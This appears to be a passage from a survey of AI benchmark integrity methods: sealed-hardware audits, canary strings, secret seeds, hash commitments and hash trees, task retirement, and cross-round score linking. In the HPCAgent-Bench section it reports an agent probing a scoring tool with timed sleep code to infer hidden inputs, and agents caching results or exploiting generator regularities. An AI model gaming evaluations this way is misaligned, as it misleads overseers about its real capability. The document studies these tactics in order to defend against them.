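Some processors can run a program in a sealed area whose memory even the owner of the machine cannot read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this feature to test a model without showing the tasks to its developer or the model's weights to the evaluator. It works as follows:

1. The sealed area starts up and creates an encryption key, and the hardware signs a statement of which software is running inside.
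2. The developer and the evaluator check this statement. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the test code and tasks, so that only the sealed area can read them.
3. The sealed area decrypts everything, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs a record that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the tasks, and a public log stores the record.

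When the company later offers the model to customers, it can run the model in another sealed area. Each customer then gets a signed record confirming that the answer came from the model that was tested. This would prevent a company from testing one version and selling another.

Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype on Amazon's cloud service with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They had to use a compressed copy because memory was limited. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarisation and toxic language.

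| Set-up | MMLU score | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed area, compressed model | 51.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | 52.6% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor, full model | 58.9% | 202 | $0.12 |

Sealing the test had no clear effect on the score, since a difference of 1.2 points on 500 questions could easily be chance. The compression probably explains much of the gap to the full model. Cost is the larger problem, because the sealed area costs about 48 times as much per token as the graphics processor. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the graphics processor.) An agent run of one million tokens, which is modest by current standards, would take about six days in the sealed area and cost $58, even with a model far too small for most agent tasks.

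Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that have the same sealing feature. When they wrote the paper, this feature did not work across several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. Agent evaluations would also require sealing the agent's containers and tools, which the prototype did not do.

The parties still have to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found ways to attack several such systems. Running the test on hardware from several makers would make the result more credible, but one broken system would be enough to leak the tasks and the weights.

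A signed record also doesn't show whether the test was any good. If the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had run its airline evaluation in sealed hardware, the hardware would have certified the Generalist's 30% result, and Liu would have had no public rollouts to regrade.

### Detecting a leak

The keeper of a hidden set needs a way to notice when it has leaked. Morla and colleagues attach a 28-character canary string to every private profile and search submissions for it. Their program looks first for an exact copy, then for near copies with up to about four changed characters, in case a model has memorised the string imperfectly.

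To measure false alarms, they ran the program on 528 texts written by models that had never been shown the string. None triggered an alarm, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.6%. The closest match had a similarity of 0.308, far below the threshold of 0.85.

But an alarm wouldn't show where the leak came from. The same string appears in the benchmark's public code, so a model that recites it may have learned it there. Morla and colleagues argue that an alarm would indicate a private leak if the model's developers never had access to the public code. That is hard to establish for any model trained on web text. A second string that appeared only in the private profiles would show whether they had leaked.

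The benchmark also gives a model almost no opportunity to output the canary string. The model replies only with a decision, a score and, in one condition, a yes-or-no request for more information, so it could have memorised all 36 private profiles without the canary appearing in its submissions. The maintainers would have a better chance of detecting this if they asked the model directly to complete the string.

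### Faults that only the keeper can find

Hidden sets also deteriorate even if they never leak. Some of Kio's tasks come from project versions that list required packages without specifying their versions. When Kio tried to install them in 2024, the installation failed because newer packages clashed with old ones. Kio wrote instructions that edit the lists before each installation. Someone has to keep checking that the tasks still work as new packages appear, since users of a hidden set cannot report the ones that break.

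Faults in private tasks can go unnoticed, and the public part of AgentFairBench suggests how many there may be. Morla and colleagues labelled each profile as a clear yes, a clear no or a borderline case, then asked one practitioner in each field to review the 48 public profiles. The practitioners agreed with 40 of the labels. For three medical profiles labelled as a clear no, the reviewer objected that the label made no sense because emergency staff decide who goes first and don't turn patients away. The 36 private profiles follow the same rules. If the same share of their labels is disputable, about six are, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

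Faults like these make the results in Kio's thesis harder to interpret. Kio attributes 67% of AutoCodeRover's failures and 73% of SWE-agent's to patches that differ significantly in logic from the project's own fix. Some of those patches may have been correct, since OpenAI found many SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests reject valid solutions. Kio confirmed that each project's own fix passes the tests, which rules out unsolvable tasks but not tests that are too narrow. Kio lists a review by experienced developers as future work.

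A keeper can have the tasks reviewed without publishing them by paying a few outside experts to review them in confidence. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a regulator sees the test code and tasks before the evaluator seals them. Either arrangement would catch faults that a reviewer can see by reading a task. It would catch fewer of the kind that emerged in Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified only after many people had run their own agents and wondered why a correct answer had failed.

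## Releasing test material later: secret seeds, commitments and retired tasks

Developers can misuse test material mainly before an agent takes the test, and outsiders need it mainly afterwards, to check the score. An evaluator can therefore limit misuse and still let outsiders check scores by choosing when to publish the material. MLPerf Inference, a hardware benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, uses this approach.

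### MLPerf's timetable

MLPerf Inference measures how fast a machine runs a trained model, such as an image classifier. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes LoadGen, a public program that sends queries to the machine and times the replies. A random seed determines which images LoadGen sends and in what order. In a scenario that imitates a busy server, the seed also determines when each query arrives.

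Companies test their own machines, so they need the seed before their results are due. Under the MLPerf submission rules as of 2024, they get it only a week before that deadline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About nine weeks before the deadline | The organisers stop changing the benchmark's code |
| Friday, one week before the deadline | Companies receive the seeds and hand in descriptions of how they convert the model's weights |
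| Friday, the deadline | Companies hand in results, code and logs |
| The next three weeks | Competitors review one another's code, file objections and correct faults |
| Wednesday of the fourth week | Results and code become public |

Releasing the seed late makes it hard to tune a machine to one sequence of queries. If engineers had the seed months ahead, they could work out which images would arrive close together and write code that groups them perfectly. The machine would then look faster than it would be with real customers, whose requests are unpredictable. A week still leaves time for some tuning, so the rules forbid tuning to the seed, and reviewers can run the machine with other seeds to see whether it slows down.

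The timetable doesn't protect the images themselves, which are public. A company could store its answers to them, so reviewers check whether repeated queries run suspiciously fast, and they sometimes substitute other images. Public images do limited harm because companies in the main division all run equivalent models and compete on speed. In an agent evaluation, the hard part is usually finding the answer, and a developer who saw the tasks a week early could solve them by hand. The evaluator should therefore run the agents itself, or at least make developers freeze them before anyone outside sees the seeds.

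### Secret seeds for generated tasks

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses seeds in this way to test teams in which one agent plans, another does the work and a third checks it. Each task has a generator that turns a seed into a folder of files, varying details such as configuration values, field names and the location of a bug. Kim and colleagues publish the generators and seeds 0 to 2, and reserve seeds from 5 upward for the leaderboard.

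Reserving the number 5 does not keep it secret, though, because anyone with the generators can produce the tasks for seeds 5 to 1,000 and train on them. The leaderboard's software also draws new seeds for each submission from a private source, which helps if there are too many possible seeds to try them all. But a large range of seeds does not help if the generator has few possible outputs. If a template chooses among ten configuration values, ten field names and five bug locations, it has only 500 versions, and a developer can generate them all.

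New seeds may also change less than they seem to. Across 50 tasks, 72% of the reserved folders differed from their public counterparts in every file. Yet much of the content stayed the same, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.71 (0 means no overlap and 1 means identical content).

Kim and colleagues acknowledge a further limit, which they call "semantic contamination". A new seed makes memorised values useless, but a model can still learn the pattern of the task. Suppose a template always hides a time-zone mistake in one of four files. A model trained on seeds 0 to 2 will have learned to look for a time-zone mistake under any other seed. Angulo and colleagues call this distributional contamination.

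An evaluator can detect memorised values by comparing an agent's scores on public and secret seeds. A large gap suggests memorisation, but the lack of a gap is no evidence against pattern learning, because a learned pattern helps equally on both kinds of seed. Testing for pattern learning requires new templates.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) uses two secret seeds. Agents try to speed up 722 programs, from short loops to machine-learning models. While working, an agent can send drafts to a scoring tool, which tests them on inputs generated from one seed and returns only the speedup. The final grade uses inputs from the other seed, so what an agent learns about the tool's inputs should not help its grade.

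One agent tried to extract hidden values from the scoring tool. It submitted code that slept for a time computed from those values, so that it could infer them from the reported speedup. It gained nothing because the final inputs were different, and its final answer was about as fast as the original program. In another test, Budanaz and colleagues kept the inputs fixed, and an agent's answer appeared to run 5,309 times faster than the baseline because it had stored an earlier result, but it was 20 times faster on new inputs.

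Secret seeds could not hide a regularity in the generator. In one search task, the agents could read a generator that always put the only match in the same part of the input. Twelve final answers searched there first and were correct on every input that generator could produce. Budanaz and colleagues rejected them because they graded final answers with a second generator, which the agents couldn't read and which put a match earlier in the input. An evaluator who publishes a generator could also keep a second one private until the test is over.

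### Committing to hidden files

A secret seed protects the test from developers but gives outsiders no protection from the evaluator, who could try twenty seeds and keep the one that favours a particular agent. Nor can outsiders tell whether hidden tasks changed after the first results came in. A commitment solves the second of these problems. The evaluator publishes a hash of the hidden files before the test and the files themselves later:

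1. Package the tasks, the injected errors with their originals and schedules, the seeds, the harness, the grader and the reporting rule in one archive.
2. Generate a long random value and keep it secret too.
3. Hash the random value and the archive together, and publish the hash where nobody can alter or backdate it, along with the date on which the archive will become public.
4. Run the agents and publish their scores.
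5. On the promised date, publish the archive and the random value.
6. Let anyone compute the hash again and compare it with the published one.

With r for the random value and H for the hash function, the published hash is:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, \text{archive})$$

A commitment must be binding, meaning that the evaluator can't find other files that match the same hash, and hiding, meaning that the hash reveals nothing about the files. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines both properties for a company that wants to prove it has not switched models after an audit.

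*Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) attributes the binding property to the hash function's collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The random value provides the hiding property. If an evaluator publishes a plain hash of a seed between 0 and 9,999, anyone can hash all 10,000 numbers in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. Hashing the seed together with a 128-bit random value makes this guessing infeasible.

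The evaluator has to keep the exact archive, because repacking the same files can change their order or time stamps and so the hash, and without the original nobody can check the commitment. The evaluator can instead publish an encrypted archive and release the key later. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) did this with the answers to ten unpublished research questions in mathematics. The questions were public, so people could try AI systems on them for about a week, until the answers came out on 13 February 2026.

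Developers can make commitments too. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose an exam in which the organisers publish a hash of the encrypted tasks and developers submit their final systems before the tasks are revealed. One harness then runs every system, and the organisers publish the tasks, code and logs. This stops the organisers from changing the tasks to suit particular systems, and it stops developers from tuning their systems to the tasks. The exam is less secure for models that stay on a company's servers, because the organisers have to rely on the company's promise not to change the version.

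### Revealing one task with a hash tree

An evaluator who hashes the archive as a whole has to reveal all of it to prove anything about one task. A hash tree avoids this. With eight tasks, for example, the evaluator hashes each one with its own random value, then hashes the results in pairs, which gives four hashes. Hashing those in pairs gives two, and hashing these together gives one, called the root, which is the only hash that has to be public.

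To reveal task 3, the evaluator publishes the task, its random value and three hashes from the tree: one for task 4, one for tasks 1 and 2 together, and one for tasks 5 to 8 together. A reader combines them step by step and checks that the result is the published root. The other seven tasks stay hidden. With 160 tasks, the reader needs at most eight hashes.

This is useful when a developer disputes a task, and it also allows spot checks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a community-run system in which contributors publish hashes of their tests and answers in advance and later reveal a random subset for others to inspect. If 16 of 160 tasks are faulty, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The evaluator must not choose the 20, but they could be picked using a lottery result announced after the commitment.

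### What a commitment does and does not prove

If the hashes match, the revealed archive is the one the evaluator committed to, so the evaluator did not delete tasks that a favoured agent had failed or rewrite the answers after seeing the results.

The match does not prove that the agents took this test, since an evaluator could commit to one archive and run another. Saved rollouts are good evidence of which test the agents took, because they contain the task text. The match also does not prove that the selection was fair. The evaluator may have tried 1,000 tasks beforehand and packaged the 200 on which its own agent did best.

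A hash also cannot show whether someone saw the files early. Before publishing their questions, Abouzaid and colleagues tried about 20 candidates on commercial models from Google and OpenAI. They turned off the option to share data for training, but they knew Google would still keep the text for three days and OpenAI for 30. They disclosed this, but the encrypted file would not have revealed it.

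The grader can also be unsound. *Relic* (2026) argues that evaluators may hide test cases but should not hide requirements. A grader that enforces a hidden requirement, as some in SWE-bench Verified did, will fail correct programs even though its hash matches the published commitment.

When an evaluator finds such a fault during the test, the commitment should not prevent a repair. Cruz and Aji's rule is to disclose the fault, correct the harness and rerun every submission. The evaluator should also keep the original files so that readers can check the old hash and see exactly what changed.

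An evaluator can abuse commitments by making many and revealing only one. Suppose it prepares ten sets of 100 tasks, publishes a hash of each in a different place, and runs two equally good agents on all ten. By the earlier estimate, the difference between the agents' scores on each set has a standard error of 4.9 points if their results have a correlation of 0.5. On the set that most favours agent A, A will lead by 7.5 points on average. The evaluator can then reveal that set, whose hash will match, without mentioning the other nine.

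A public register makes this harder if every evaluator has to number its commitments and account for those it never opened. For generated tasks, the evaluator can also avoid choosing the seed itself. It publishes the generator, waits until developers have frozen their agents, then takes the seed from a public lottery and runs the test immediately. Nobody can prepare for the seed, even though it is public from the start.

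Some evaluators plan to keep part of their test material secret permanently. *PartHackBench* (2026) records a hash of its task list and promises to publish the specifications of its 18 held-out tasks, but the expected values will stay sealed. *IBIB* (2026), a test of AI systems for businesses, has a public protocol and checking tools but keeps its documents and answers private. In both cases, outsiders can check part of the procedure but not the answer key.

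### Replacing old tasks and publishing them

An evaluator who replaces tasks regularly can publish the old ones without ending the benchmark. LiveCodeBench, introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records when each appeared, so a tester can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. SWE-rebench, introduced in 2025 by researchers at Nebius, applies the idea to agents by automatically turning recent bug reports and fixes from GitHub into tasks. Its leaderboard marks results as possibly contaminated when the model is newer than some of the tasks.

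An agent could still look up the answers to recent tasks from public sources during the test. SWE-rebench needs a bug's real fix to build the grader, so an agent with web access might find that fix online. New tasks have also had fewer users to find their faults.

New tasks can also run short. Programmers fix bugs every day, but Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable research questions a year. They did not consider their ten questions a benchmark, partly because the set was so small and had no formal grading scheme. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the next round, a more formal test in which the organisers graded four systems themselves.

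PeerBench would retire a fixed fraction of its tasks each round. Outsiders could study the retired tasks, but nobody could use them for new scores. The rule for retiring tasks should be public even while the tasks are secret, because an evaluator who decides case by case can retire the tasks its own agent fails. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators protect current items but disclose how they produce, test and retire them.

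### Linking the scores of successive rounds

Suppose agent A solves 60 of the 100 tasks in one round, and a year later agent B solves 66 of 100 in the next. B may be better, or the new tasks may be easier. If the two rounds share no tasks, readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

Now suppose that 40 of the tasks appeared in both rounds and that each agent solved 24 of them. B's lead comes entirely from the other 60 tasks in each round, of which A solved 36 and B solved 42. The best guess is that the agents are equally good and the new tasks are easier. This guess is rough because the difference between their scores on 40 shared tasks has a standard error of about 7.7 points if the correlation between the agents' results is 0.5.

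Educational testers use the same method to compare exams from different years. A common model gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b:

$$P(\text{agent } a \text{ solves task } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_a - b_i)}}$$

A task that appears in both rounds has the same difficulty in each, which puts the agents' abilities on one scale. If the rounds share no tasks and no agents, adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty in the second round changes no prediction, so the results cannot show whether the later agents are better.

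The evaluator can also link two rounds by running the same agent on both. This uses all the tasks in both rounds, but the agent's model has to remain available, so a stored copy of an open-weight model is a good choice.

Where neither link exists, the evaluator can try to write new tasks of equal difficulty. Cruz and Aji cite GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems written to resemble an older public set, GSM8k. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems. This drop measures contamination only to the extent that the two sets are equally hard.

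Shared tasks have to stay secret longer than the others. If they leak between rounds, agent B will do unusually well on them, and the calculation will overestimate both B's ability and the difficulty of the new tasks. Errors also accumulate across rounds. If each link has an independent standard error of four points, a comparison across four links has a standard error of eight.

### An example with 200 tasks

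Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks with planted errors and tests an agent on all of them. On 1 January 2027 it publishes the harness, the scaffold, the grader and the reporting rule. It also publishes 40 randomly chosen tasks with their planted errors, seeds and the agent's rollouts. It places the other 160 tasks, with their errors, seeds and rollouts, in a hash tree and publishes the root. It also publishes the overall mix of errors and a list of which tasks the agent solved, using neutral labels for the hidden ones. It promises to release everything a year later.

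The agent solved 24 of the 40 public tasks and 88 of the 160 hidden ones, for a total score of 56%.

| | 1 January 2027 | During the year | 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Results on 40 tasks from the rollouts; the 56% only from the list of passes | The same, plus any task the evaluator reveals early | The whole score from the rollouts |
| Rerun | Anyone can rerun 40 tasks | The evaluator can also rerun the 160 hidden tasks | Anyone can rerun all 200, if the model still exists |
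| Replicate | Others can write similar tasks from the 40 examples and the mix of faults | The same | Others can follow all 200 tasks and their errors |

On the first day, readers can check that the list contains 112 passes, but they have to trust the grader's verdicts on the hidden tasks. The agent scored five percentage points higher on the public tasks than on the hidden ones. This gap is no cause for suspicion, because the difference between random groups of 40 and 160 tasks has a standard error of about nine points.

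The public tasks become less reliable during the year as developers train on them. If a later agent solves 85% of the public tasks and 60% of the hidden ones, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and readers should rely on the hidden score. If a developer disputes one hidden task, the evaluator can reveal it through the hash tree, remove it from the hidden set and recalculate every agent's score on the remaining 159.

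After a year, outsiders can verify the root and regrade all the rollouts. Suppose they find that the grader wrongly rejected six of the agent's solutions to hidden tasks. The score rises from 56% to 59%, but customers have relied on the wrong figure for a year. The model may also have been withdrawn, which would rule out a rerun. The evaluator can reduce that risk by setting the release date before the model's announced retirement, or by including an open-weight model in the original test.

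The 160 tasks can no longer serve as a hidden set once they are released, so the evaluator needs new ones before then. It should run several current agents on both the old and the new tasks just before the release, because agents that come out later may have trained on the old ones.

The evaluator could instead publish 40 hidden tasks every three months and replace them with 40 new ones. Outsiders would find some of the faults within three months. Successive hidden sets would share 120 of their 160 tasks, and the difference between two agents' scores on those 120 tasks would have a standard error of about 4.5 points.
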